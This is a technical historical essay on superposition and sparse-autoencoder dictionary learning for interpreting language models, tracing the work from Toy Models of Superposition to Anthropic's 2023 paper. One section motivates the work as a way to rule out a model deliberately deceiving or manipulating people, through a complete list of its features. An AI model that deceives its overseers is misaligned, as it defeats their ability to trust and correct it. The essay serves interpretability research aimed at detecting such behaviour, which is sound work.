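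One feature needs two neurons for this, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. The network had 100 features. When they were dense, every neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active one time in ten, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at one time in a thousand, all of them were highly polysemantic. At sparsity levels between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would appear to represent one feature and their weaker ones a mixture, much as the SoLU team had observed in language models.

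"Toy Models of Superposition" gave the first sign that a network could compute with superposed features as well as store them. If real MLP layers do the same, examining their neurons one by one will never fully explain them, and researchers need a dictionary for those layers as much as for the residual stream.

The evidence that real models resemble the toy models was weak. Elhage and colleagues called agreement with known facts their "best validation". For example, the toy models link rarer features to more polysemantic neurons, and polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. But they knew these facts before they built the models, so the agreement is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been. Some of the facts may also have another cause, since Anthropic's team showed a year later that polysemantic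 neurons can form without superposition.

The researchers also built some of what a sceptic would question into the set-up. They made the features independent, sparse and numerous, and used a loss that rewards the network for preserving every feature. The experiments show that ordinary training produces superposition under these conditions. It was still unknown whether the features of text are like that, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

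### How many features can fit

Compressed sensing gives a limit on superposition. Suppose there are n features, at most k of them active at once, and m dimensions. Recovering the features requires

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

The symbol Ω means that m must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets. The same formula appeared earlier as the number of measurements sufficient for recovery. Here it is also necessary, so it limits how many features a layer can hold.

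Elhage and colleagues prove a version of this limit for their toy model in an appendix. They assume the network reproduces every sparse list of features closely, and that its directions meet the technical condition from compressed sensing. Keeping the k largest outputs and solving for the exact values would then turn the network into a sparse recovery algorithm. Khanh Do Ba and three colleagues proved in 2010 that no such algorithm exists when m is below the limit.

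At first sight the formula leaves room for an enormous number of features. With k fixed at 20, going from 10,000 features to 20,000 raises k log(n/k) only from 124 to 138. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability, twice as many features means twice as many active at once, and the value doubles to 249. Putting k = (1 − S)n into the formula gives

m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S))

so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The proportion depends heavily on sparsity. Leaving aside the constant, there is room for about 4 features per dimension when each is active 10% of the time, 22 at 1%, and 145 at 0.1%.

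This is a reason to choose a large dictionary, but it doesn't determine how large, because nobody knew how sparse a language model's features were.

### Listing every feature

The paper ties all this to safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted good reason to believe that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, even in ways nobody has thought to test. They proposed making a complete list of the model's features, so that researchers could make claims about all of them rather than only the ones they happened to find.

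The simplest such claim would be that a model has no feature for deception. "Toy Models of Superposition" presents this as unlikely to work, because a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A more useful claim would be that the features for deception aren't involved in certain circuits.

If a network had one neuron per feature, a list of its neurons would be a list of its features. Superposition prevents this. But a researcher who knew every feature's direction could use compressed sensing to recover, with high probability, which features are active in any given activation. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that produces the complete list of features a "solution to superposition". They argued that circuit analysis also depends on such a solution, because of polysemantic neurons. Even a simple check, such as comparing an activation with those from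 known examples of deception, can mislead when unrelated features have overlapping directions.

This goal was far more demanding than any in the earlier work on dictionaries. Neither Arora's group nor Yun's needed a complete dictionary, but a safety argument of this kind fails if the dictionary misses a dangerous feature.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three possible solutions.

The first is to **build models without superposition**. In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removes it but raises the loss. The increase would probably be large in a language model. Large models store facts about people whom the training text mentions less than once in a million tokens, and superposition lets them represent such rare features without giving each one its own neuron. But the increase may come from the usual design, in which the model computes every neuron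 for every input. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons at a time, could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation and might need less superposition. The phase change was also encouraging, because it suggested that superposition might disappear completely under the right conditions rather than just shrink.

The second is to **find an overcomplete basis afterwards** by leaving the model unchanged and learning a dictionary from its activations. The third is a **hybrid** approach of training a model with less superposition so that a dictionary is easier to find. If training has already settled on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, reducing it slightly should hardly change the loss.

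"Toy Models of Superposition" presents all three approaches as ones that should work on toy models but look very difficult for large language models. Its list of open questions shows a preference for the first approach. The question it describes as most important in practice is how to control whether superposition occurs, which belongs to that approach.

### "Relatively standard", with four difficulties

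Elhage and colleagues described the second approach as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". A footnote defines the problem as finding two matrices, one of them sparse, whose product approximates a matrix of activations. This is the 1996 model in matrix form. The approach can't harm the performance of the model being studied, but they listed four ways in which it is harder than preventing superposition.

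**The number of features is unknown.** In a model without superposition, a researcher could find it by counting neurons, but a dictionary can have any number of columns, so the researcher has to choose how many to use. This was an old problem with partial answers, such as the stability check that Arora and his co-authors had used.

**The features are not part of the network's visible structure.** Researchers can point to neurons and attention heads in the code, but a dictionary describes "virtual neurons", which they must do further work to connect to the weights. Researchers who studied word vectors had never faced this problem.

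Applying dictionary learning to a very large model is a massive engineering problem. The matrix of activations might have millions of neurons on one side and billions of tokens on the other, and the dictionary might need at least a thousand times as many entries as the model has neurons. AI companies were set up to train models, which is a different kind of large computation.

When researchers discourage superposition while a model trains, the harm from interference also pushes the model away from superposition. After training, the superposition is fixed, and nothing in the model's training makes it easier to undo.

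The engineering difficulty was probably the main reason the approach looked distant, but it applied only to the most ambitious version. Recording a million neurons over a billion tokens would produce 10¹⁵ numbers. Yun and her co-authors had processed about 3 × 10¹⁰ for BERT, some 30,000 times fewer, in two days on a consumer graphics card. Nothing in the list ruled out starting with a small model, one layer at a time. Yet the paper doesn't mention trying this, and its first version doesn't mention that it had already been done.

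### The first version and the later text

"Toy Models of Superposition" exists as a preprint and as a web page that was revised after publication. The two versions differ most in their coverage of dictionary learning.

| | First preprint | Later web text |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the idea of superposition | Work on polysemantic neurons in image networks | Arora and colleagues, then Goh, with the work on neurons in parallel |
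| Name of the second approach | Sparse coding | Sparse coding "(or dictionary learning)" |
| Earlier attempts at it | None cited | Cited |
| Section on dictionary learning | None | From Olshausen's early work through MOD and K-SVD to autoencoders |
| The four difficulties | Listed | Unchanged |

The first preprint of "Toy Models of Superposition" has 57 references. They include Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and a good deal of work on compressed sensing, but not Arora's work, Goh's 2016 post, K-SVD, the sparse word vectors or the BERT dictionary. The discussion of origins cites a 2019 paper on storing several complete models in one set of weights. Bruno Olshausen and Yubei Chen, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on the BERT dictionary.

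Goh's absence is also odd because he had co-written the 2020 paper on circuits, and Elhage and colleagues thanked him in the first preprint for detailed feedback and discussed a different piece of his work. They also knew about sparse coding, which they had praised in their SoLU paper three months earlier. But the preprint gives no indication that anyone had already applied the method to the activations of trained networks.

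In the later text, Elhage and colleagues thank Manjari Narayan and Trenton Bricken, who became the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper on dictionary learning, for pointing out "valuable related work we originally missed". They don't say which works these were. In the new section, they call sparse coding "probably the most natural mathematical formulation" of the search for feature directions, and say that the situation "seems quite optimistic". They add that the same problem is usually called sparse coding in neuroscience, dictionary learning in computer science and sparse frame design in mathematics, which may help explain why they missed relevant work.

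Some of that optimism came from new results. The section mentions an early success by Lee Sharkey and his colleagues from December 2022, so its current wording was written at least three months after the preprint. The comparison is good evidence that the original literature review was incomplete. It doesn't show that a complete review would have changed the team's plans, because they had reasons to prefer the first approach regardless of who had tried the second.

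### What was new to someone who knew dictionary learning

A specialist in sparse coding would have recognised most of the methods in Toy Models of Superposition. The linear sparse model, the overcomplete dictionary, the algorithms and the practice of testing on artificial data with known parts were all old, and the paper did not make a dictionary easier to compute. Even the toy network resembles a sparse autoencoder with its two steps in reverse order. It first compresses many features into few dimensions, then recovers them with a linear map followed by a ReLU, the same form as the encoder of a common kind of sparse autoencoder.

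*Toy Models of Superposition* would have given the specialist a more general reason to expect the method to suit neural networks than Arora's theory, which covered only word vectors. In the toy models, a network trained by gradient descent will build an overcomplete set of directions when its features are sparse, more numerous than its dimensions and useful enough to represent. Elhage and colleagues strengthened the claim in the later version of the text, calling sparse structure in superposition the "ground truth" of their toy models, and not just a convenient way for a researcher to describe them.

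That claim answers a doubt about the factors Yun and her co-authors found, which might have reflected the text more than BERT. The theory made it plausible that the network itself uses such directions, but it offered no way to check a particular direction in a real model, where the true features are unknown. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) treats that check as separate from extracting the features with sparse coding, and requires quantitative measures of interpretability to establish whether the features match human concepts. The 2022 paper has no such measure for dictionaries.

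The paper also made the problem seem more important. Earlier work had used dictionaries to improve word vectors or to show what BERT represents. Elhage and colleagues presented superposition as the obstacle to what they saw as the most promising route to safety guarantees, and dictionary learning as one of three ways around it. This gave researchers who cared about safety a reason to work for a year on a method that had previously raised benchmark scores by a few points.

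Finally, *Toy Models* reached people who were likely to act on it, whereas the BERT paper had appeared at a workshop on language processing. The first preprint of *Toy Models* included comments from researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI who had reproduced parts of it from an early draft. The web page later gained more comments, several describing new work that the paper had prompted. In one, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture wrote that they had set out to tackle the difficulties listed under the second approach.

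## Sparse autoencoders on language models, December 2022 to October 2023

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported an attempt to learn a dictionary from the activations of a trained language model. Their method, described in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, worked on artificial data, but the results on the language model were inconclusive. By October 2023, two other groups had learned dictionaries that passed much stricter tests than Yun and her co-authors had run on BERT. Both groups used almost the same method as the interim report, so the improvement must have come from smaller changes.

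### A test with known answers

Like Olshausen and Field in 1996, the Conjecture team began with data whose parts they knew. They chose 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of about five of them, each scaled by a number between 0 and 1. Some directions were more common than others. The team also wanted some directions to tend to occur together, but their procedure fixed each direction's probability and then decided independently whether each was active, so directions occurred together only by chance.

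They trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dc

Here W and b are the encoder's weights and constants, c is the sparse code, and D is the dictionary, with every column held at length one. Training minimised

(1/h)‖x − x′‖² + (α/J)‖c‖₁

where h is the number of dimensions, J is the number of directions in the dictionary, and α sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

To measure recovery, they found the learned direction closest to each true direction and averaged the similarities. They called this the *mean max cosine similarity*, or MMCS:

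MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

where F_g is one of the G true directions. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned ones are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The closest matches have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. The order of the learned directions makes no difference. Surplus and duplicate directions don't lower the score either, so a high MMCS shows that the true directions are in the dictionary but not that everything in the dictionary is true.

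With α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This was a "slight surprise" to the team, who had thought it might settle on other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. When α was too low, the autoencoder did reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

Theoretical results differed on how hard the problem was. Among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.3, so the coherence bound guarantees a unique sparsest code only when at most two directions are active, even if the dictionary is already known. By the average-case formula, however, the problem was easy. Ignoring the constant, the formula requires 5 log(512/5), or about 23, numbers per data point, and each data point had 256. The Conjecture team also cited a textbook proof by John Wright and Yi Ma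 that minimising an L1 penalty can recover directions of this kind.

### An inconclusive result on a language model

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the team needed indirect signs that a dictionary had the right size and penalty. They found three using the artificial data.

- **Dead units.** Hidden units almost never died while the dictionary was no larger than the true number of directions. They began to die when the dictionary or the penalty was too large.
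- **A flat stretch in the loss.** The reconstruction error stayed roughly constant over a range of penalties around the right one, then jumped.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** A dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that have both found the true directions should match. The MMCS between a dictionary and larger ones peaked at the true size. Arora and his co-authors had used similar reasoning in their stability check.

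The team then trained its own six-layer transformer, with 31 million parameters, on Wikipedia and learned dictionaries from its MLP activations, which have 1,024 numbers each. No units died, even with 102,400 directions. The loss had no clear peak that would identify the right settings. The MMCS between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. Unrelated random directions would score at most about 0.14 at these sizes, so the dictionaries were more similar than chance, but changing the dictionary size still produced mostly different directions.

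Taken at face value, the absence of dead units meant the model had more than 100,000 features, or 400 for each dimension of its residual stream. The team recommended "a very heavy pinch of salt" and listed seven possible explanations for the mismatch with the artificial data. These included insufficient training, background noise, features that don't correspond to a single direction, and artificial data with too little superposition. They planned to continue, but wrote that models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. Sharkey later regretted giving the number because he felt many readers had taken it too seriously.

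### Two mistakes

In a later comment on the report, Sharkey identified a mistake in the loss. He had divided the L1 penalty by the number of directions in the dictionary to keep the penalty per direction roughly constant. But the number of features in the data does not grow with the dictionary, so a larger dictionary needs at least as much total penalty.

Multiplying the whole loss by h turns it into the usual objective, with λ = αh/J. For the language model, h was 1,024, so λ equalled α in a dictionary of 1,024 directions but only α/100 in one of 102,400. The Conjecture report had noted that larger dictionaries needed larger values of α, but treated this as a complication of the method and used a search over both settings together. Logan Smith, one of the researchers who took up the work in 2023, found the cause. The weak penalty may also help explain why no units died in the largest dictionaries,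 because the penalty drives surplus units to zero.

Sharkey also strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. The team had stored about 15 million activation vectors, only about 150 for each direction in the largest dictionary, and a rare feature might appear in very few of them. The losses had roughly levelled off, but the team had already noted that directions can keep changing after that.

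### The update and the replications

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Minor sparse coding update* on 30 April 2023, reporting work they had done in January and February. They made the artificial data harder by raising the number of true directions per dimension from two to eight, and made the language model easier by cutting the width of its residual stream from 256 to 16.

This time they also reported what the directions stood for. In a random sample of 31, they found one for full stops after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr", one for Greek letters, one for patients in a medical context, and one for the first 9 in years such as 1987. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as possibly dead. Some of the others also activated on unrelated text, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". They based these labels on the text that activated each direction most strongly, which the SoLU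 team had already found to be an unreliable guide to weaker activations. Sharkey and colleagues listed several next steps, including larger models, automatic labels, edits to activations, and comparisons with neurons and random directions.

Other researchers soon took most of those steps. Bricken and colleagues report that Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben partly replicated the Conjecture results in June 2023. They released code for the artificial data, which the interim report had not included. Smith then applied an autoencoder to an MLP layer of a six-layer language model and found readable features, including one for dollar signs in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. He next moved on to the residual stream. On 17 July, less than seven weeks after the first replication, Cunningham posted evidence that a language model could describe such features better than it could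 describe neurons.

### A score for interpretability

Until then, researchers had judged transformer dictionaries mainly by reading text. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had recently published a way to score neurons automatically, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to dictionaries in their paper of September 2023. (The conference version of 2024 lists Huben as the first author.) They computed each feature's automated interpretability score in four steps:

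1. Take 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Give GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activations, along with the numbers, and ask it what the feature responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 this description and ten other fragments without the numbers. Five contain strong activations and five are random. Ask it to predict the activation on each token.
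4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. The first five features in one dictionary, which were not selected for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description of the feature that scored 0.55 was the letter "W" and words beginning with "w". The description of the feature that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to almost any sentence.

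Each score depends on only 640 tokens. Including strongly activating fragments also makes prediction easier, because GPT-3.5 can do well just by distinguishing strong activations from near-zero ones. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, the scores fell considerably, but the dictionaries still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

### Comparisons and an intervention

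Cunningham and colleagues trained a slightly simpler autoencoder than Conjecture's. It uses one matrix M both to detect features and to rebuild the activation:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Mᵀc

They minimised ‖x − x′‖² + α‖c‖₁, so the penalty no longer weakened as the dictionary grew.

They compared the scores of 150 dictionary features in each layer with the scores of individual residual-stream dimensions, random directions, principal components and directions from *independent component analysis* (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of the data is as far as possible from a bell curve, so it too tends to find directions whose values are mostly near zero and occasionally large. The dictionary features scored much higher in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the dictionary had almost no advantage over the alternatives.

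The decline could mean that autoencoders work less well in later layers. It could also come from the scoring, because the best description of a late feature is often its effect on the next word, and GPT-4 was given only the text that activated the feature. Cunningham and colleagues described a last-layer feature that responded to text in brackets and raised the probability of a closing bracket, an effect that makes its meaning clear.

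Dictionaries with half as many directions as activation dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The superposition theory predicts more features than dimensions, so these scores don't support that prediction. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, though.

The intervention test addressed the main gap in the work on BERT, which was whether the model uses the directions. Take a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which Pythia-410M should complete with "Bob". A second version has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". The researchers ran the model on the second version and saved its feature values. They then ran it on the original and replaced the values of a chosen set of features, F, with the saved ones:

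x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

Here c̄_j is the saved value of feature j, c_j is its value in the original sentence, and f_j is its direction. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The model then continued from the edited activations, and the researchers measured how far its predictions were from those for the "Vanessa" sentence.

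In the main experiment, on layer 11, replacing a few dictionary features brought the predictions closer to the target than replacing the same number of principal components, and it changed the activations less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to be responsible. However, a stronger penalty made the reconstruction worse and left the predictions further from the target even after many replacements. The test covers one narrow task, but it is better evidence than anything in the 2021 paper that a transformer uses its dictionary features.

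Cunningham and colleagues also reported two failures. When they replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and this increase shows that the reconstructions had lost a lot of information the model uses. In most MLP layers, so many features were inactive that the remaining ones were no longer overcomplete. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough to score.

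### Eight billion activations

Bricken and colleagues, who had worked on autoencoders in parallel with the other group, published their results on 4 October 2023. They solved much of the problem with MLP layers, but in a far smaller model. They chose a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons because it was the simplest language model they did not understand. Only a roughly linear step separates its neurons from the output, so a researcher can calculate directly which next tokens each feature makes more likely.

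In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), Robert Huben estimated that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the Pythia models his team had used. These counts exclude the tables that translate between tokens and vectors.

| | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2022 | September 2023 | October 2023 |
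| Activations | MLP | Mainly residual stream | MLP |
| Training vectors | About 15 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Largest dictionary, relative to the activation's width | 100 times | 8 times | 256 times |
| L1 penalty | Divided by dictionary size | Not divided | Not divided |
| Encoder and dictionary weights | Separate | Shared | Separate |
| Dead units | Watched as a sign of size | Left dead | Replaced |

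Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They preferred autoencoders to classical algorithms partly because autoencoders can handle very large datasets. They took 250 activation vectors from each of 40 million passages, 10 billion in all, and used 8 billion of them, each once. That is about 2 million vectors for each of the 4,096 features. They judged, subjectively, that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

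They also replaced dead units at four points during training. A unit counted as dead if it had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They picked inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly and reset each dead unit's weights to point toward one of them, which gave the unit something useful to represent. The new encoder weights were small, so a revived unit responded only weakly at first and did not disrupt the others. Makhzani and Frey's 2013 remedy was instead to keep units from dying.

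Separate encoder and decoder weights help when two features have similar directions. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. With shared weights, the second unit outputs 0.8 even though its feature is inactive. If the encoder uses (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) instead, the outputs are 1 and 0. The decoder still uses the original directions to rebuild the activation, while the encoder's weights point further apart to distinguish the features. Bricken and colleagues found this pattern in their trained autoencoders.

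### How readable the features were

In their work on SoLU, the Anthropic researchers had looked mainly at a neuron's strongest activations. This time, Adam Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activations without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. His scale, which went up to 14, covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activating text and the effect on the next token. He scored 412 parts of the activation range, from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron stood for.

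These differences are large, but the only rater was one of the paper's authors. Features also did better than neurons in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted feature activations better than neuron activations. Claude also had to pick out the next tokens that a feature promoted, using only its own description of what activated the feature. It was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

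A further check raised a problem with the automated score. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. Those features had a higher median automated score than the real model's features. Many of them each responded to a single token wherever it appeared, which made them very easy to describe. However, Jermyn's ratings were higher for the real model's features, and Claude's guesses about next tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model.

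A high automated score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. This problem affects the comparisons by Cunningham and colleagues less, because they applied every method to the same model. Still, part of the dictionaries' large advantage in early layers could come from features for single tokens, which are probably most common there.

Detailed studies of single features gave stronger evidence. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. The neuron that best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers fixed the feature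 at its highest value, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic script.

They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and the dictionary learned from it had a nearly identical Arabic feature. Across all features, the median correlation with the closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Conjecture's dictionaries had disagreed with each other even when they came from the same model, although Conjecture measured similarity differently.

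### How much of the layer the dictionary explained

Bricken and colleagues measured completeness by comparing the model's loss with the MLP layer intact, with its activations set to zero, and with its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 1 and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.21, the dictionary recovers 79% of the layer's reduction in loss, which was the result for the dictionary of 4,096 features. The dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

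These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that even a crude replacement looks good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues regarded them as overestimates and found that a model trained with a much smaller MLP layer could reach similar percentages. The last few percent may also require a disproportionate number of rare features.

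The different dictionary sizes led them to reconsider how many features a model has. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three for the same text. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, while the third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They called this *feature splitting*. A small dictionary can therefore give a coarse but useful summary, and a larger one adds detail. The Conjecture team had put much of their effort into finding the one correct size, which now seemed less important.

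Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on a different one-layer model. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he confirmed that many features were interpretable and released two trained autoencoders. About 92% of his features were spread over more than ten neurons, so most would be hard to find by examining individual neurons. But more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. In February 2024, Anthropic's team reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a similar cluster came from the L1 penalty, which was making features inactive before training gave them a useful direction.

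### What removed each obstacle

| Obstacle at the end of 2022 | What removed or reduced it | Type of solution |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty weakened as the dictionary grew | Removing the division by dictionary size | Corrected mistake |
| Large dictionaries had too few examples of each feature | Billions of activation vectors instead of millions | More data |
| No true features to compare with | Automated scores, blinded ratings and edits to activations | Ideas, mostly from work on neurons and circuits |
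| Units died in MLP layers | Replacing them during training | Idea |
| Nobody knew the right number of features | Treating different sizes as coarser and finer descriptions | Idea |
| Features were hard to connect to the model's weights | Choosing a model with one layer | Simpler problem |

Cunningham and colleagues found readable features in the residual stream with 5 to 50 million vectors, a range that includes Conjecture's 15 million, so more data was not always necessary. Their dictionaries were much smaller, which left more training examples per direction. They had also corrected the penalty and moved away from the MLP layers. For residual-stream features, these changes probably mattered more than the total amount of data.

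Data probably mattered more for MLP layers, where the same group had only mixed success. Bricken and colleagues used more data, but they also used a smaller language model, replaced dead units and kept the encoder weights separate from the decoder weights. They did not systematically test each change on its own, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from data.

None of this fixed the L1 penalty's tendency to make coefficients too small, as it did in the three-direction example. Sharkey listed this among the method's remaining problems. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to reduce the biases that the penalty introduces (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

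## Whether computing power, models or tests were missing before 2023

Researchers in 2023 had faster hardware, more text and more public language models than researchers in 2013, and they could use GPT-4 to grade features. If the lack of one of these resources explains the delay, that resource should have become available shortly before the successful work began.

### The cost of a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues don't report how much compute they used to train their dictionaries, but they give enough detail to estimate it. The compute figures in this comparison are rough estimates from published sizes, and none of the groups reported them.

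Their main dictionary has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, each 512 by 4,096, which makes 4.2 million weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each activation vector. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, compute the output, and about four work out how to adjust the weights. One million steps of 8,192 vectors each make 8.2 billion vectors, so the total is

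4.2 million × 6 × 8.2 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Yun and colleagues learned their BERT dictionary on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card that went on sale in 2017. Its nominal top speed is about 11.3 trillion operations per second, though programs rarely come close to that. Learning Anthropic's main dictionary on this card would take 17 hours at 30% of top speed, or about two days at 10%, as long as the BERT dictionary took. Even on a top consumer card from 2013, with a nominal speed of about 5 trillion operations per second, it would take less than two days at 30%.

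| Dictionary | Vectors processed | Operations | Time on a 1080 Ti at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 4,096 features | 8.2 billion | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 17 hours |
| Bricken and colleagues, 131,072 features | 8.2 billion | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 22 days |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 8,192 features | 150 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1¼ hours |
| O'Neill and Klindt, 16,896 features | 406 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 hours |

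The row for Cunningham and colleagues is calculated for the wider of their two main models, with eight features per dimension and three passes over 50 million vectors, the upper end of their usual range. They report that runs with this much data took under an hour on an A40, which is newer than the 2017 card and has about three times its nominal speed, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. They trained some dictionaries for ten passes, which would take about four hours on the 2017 card with the same settings.

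Storage was not a serious obstacle either. At two bytes per number, 8.2 billion vectors of 512 numbers take up about 8 terabytes, which would have fitted on one of the larger hard drives on sale in 2017. The runs by Cunningham and colleagues needed 100 gigabytes at most.

The language model also has to be run to produce the activations. This took little compute for Anthropic's one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues ran it on 40 million passages, which would add less than a fifth to the compute for the main dictionary even if each passage had 1,000 tokens. But running Pythia-410M on 50 million tokens would take the 2017 card about two and a half hours, longer than training the dictionary.

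The most expensive part of Anthropic's experiment was probably training the language model. Bricken and colleagues trained it for far longer than usual, on 100 billion tokens, because they hoped this would give it cleaner features. If its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's, most of its weights were in the table that turns its final vector into a prediction, and training would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two weeks on the 2017 card. A group with less money could have trained for a shorter time or used an existing model.

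A research project also needs many runs. Bricken and colleagues published features from 90 dictionaries, and 90 runs the size of the main one would take nine weeks on a single 1080 Ti. A university group with eight of these cards could finish them in just over a week.

Computing power limited work on the largest models. Bricken and colleagues consider a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary a hundred times as wide. The autoencoder needed to learn it would have about 20 billion weights, and they thought training it might take more computation than training the language model. This helps explain why nobody had a dictionary for a leading model in 2019, but not why so few people had one for a small model.

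### Models and text

| Release | Date | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Late 2018 | Dictionaries for activations that depend on context |
| GPT-2, smallest version | February 2019 | Tests of how a feature changes the next word |
| The Pile | End of 2020 | Billions of training vectors from varied text, with no repeats |
| Pythia | 2023 | Comparisons between models of many sizes trained on the same public text |

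The 2021 dictionary was learned from BERT's activations, so a suitable model already existed. BERT predicts missing words rather than the next word, but researchers could still have removed a feature and checked whether its predictions changed.

GPT-2 was closer to the models that researchers studied in 2023. In 2024, O'Neill and Klindt trained a sparse autoencoder on the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 9 of its smallest version. They used text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data that dates from 2019. On average, about 40 features were active per token, and the squared error was 6.2% of the error from always predicting the average activation. Both the model and the text were available five years earlier. On the 2017 card, running GPT-2 on the text would have taken roughly as long as the five hours of autoencoder training.

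The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from many sources, mattered more to Bricken and colleagues, who found that training an autoencoder without repeating any data was important for the best results. But large collections of text existed before the Pile. GloVe's developers had trained one set of word vectors on 840 billion tokens of web text in 2014, and Arora and colleagues had used 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in 2016. The Pile added convenience and variety, which would mainly have affected the features a dictionary contained.

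The release date of the Pythia models does not explain the delay. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two Pythia models, and the smaller one has 70 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2. Anthropic and Conjecture trained their own small transformers instead of using public models, which anyone with a graphics card could have done after Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017.

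### Autoencoders and classical algorithms

Sparse autoencoders were already old by 2022. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends them for discovering unknown concepts, credits the version with an L1 penalty to a 2011 work by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng. The Adam training algorithm, which both 2023 groups used, dates from 2014.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before settling on autoencoders. They report that standard dictionary learning had "significant issues with overfitting", meaning it fitted its training examples better than new ones, but give no measurements. They also wanted a method that could handle very large datasets, and worried that classical methods might be "too strong".

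The autoencoder was necessary for Anthropic's amount of data, but not for a smaller study. Yun and colleagues found that FISTA usually converged within 300 passes. Each pass multiplies by the dictionary twice, so with a dictionary of 512 by 4,096, finding the sparse code for one vector takes about 2.5 billion operations. An autoencoder needs about 25 million per vector, including the weight updates. On the 2017 card, processing Anthropic's 8.2 billion vectors would therefore take about 70 days with FISTA and 17 hours with the autoencoder. FISTA could process 40 million vectors, as many as Yun and colleagues used, in about eight hours.

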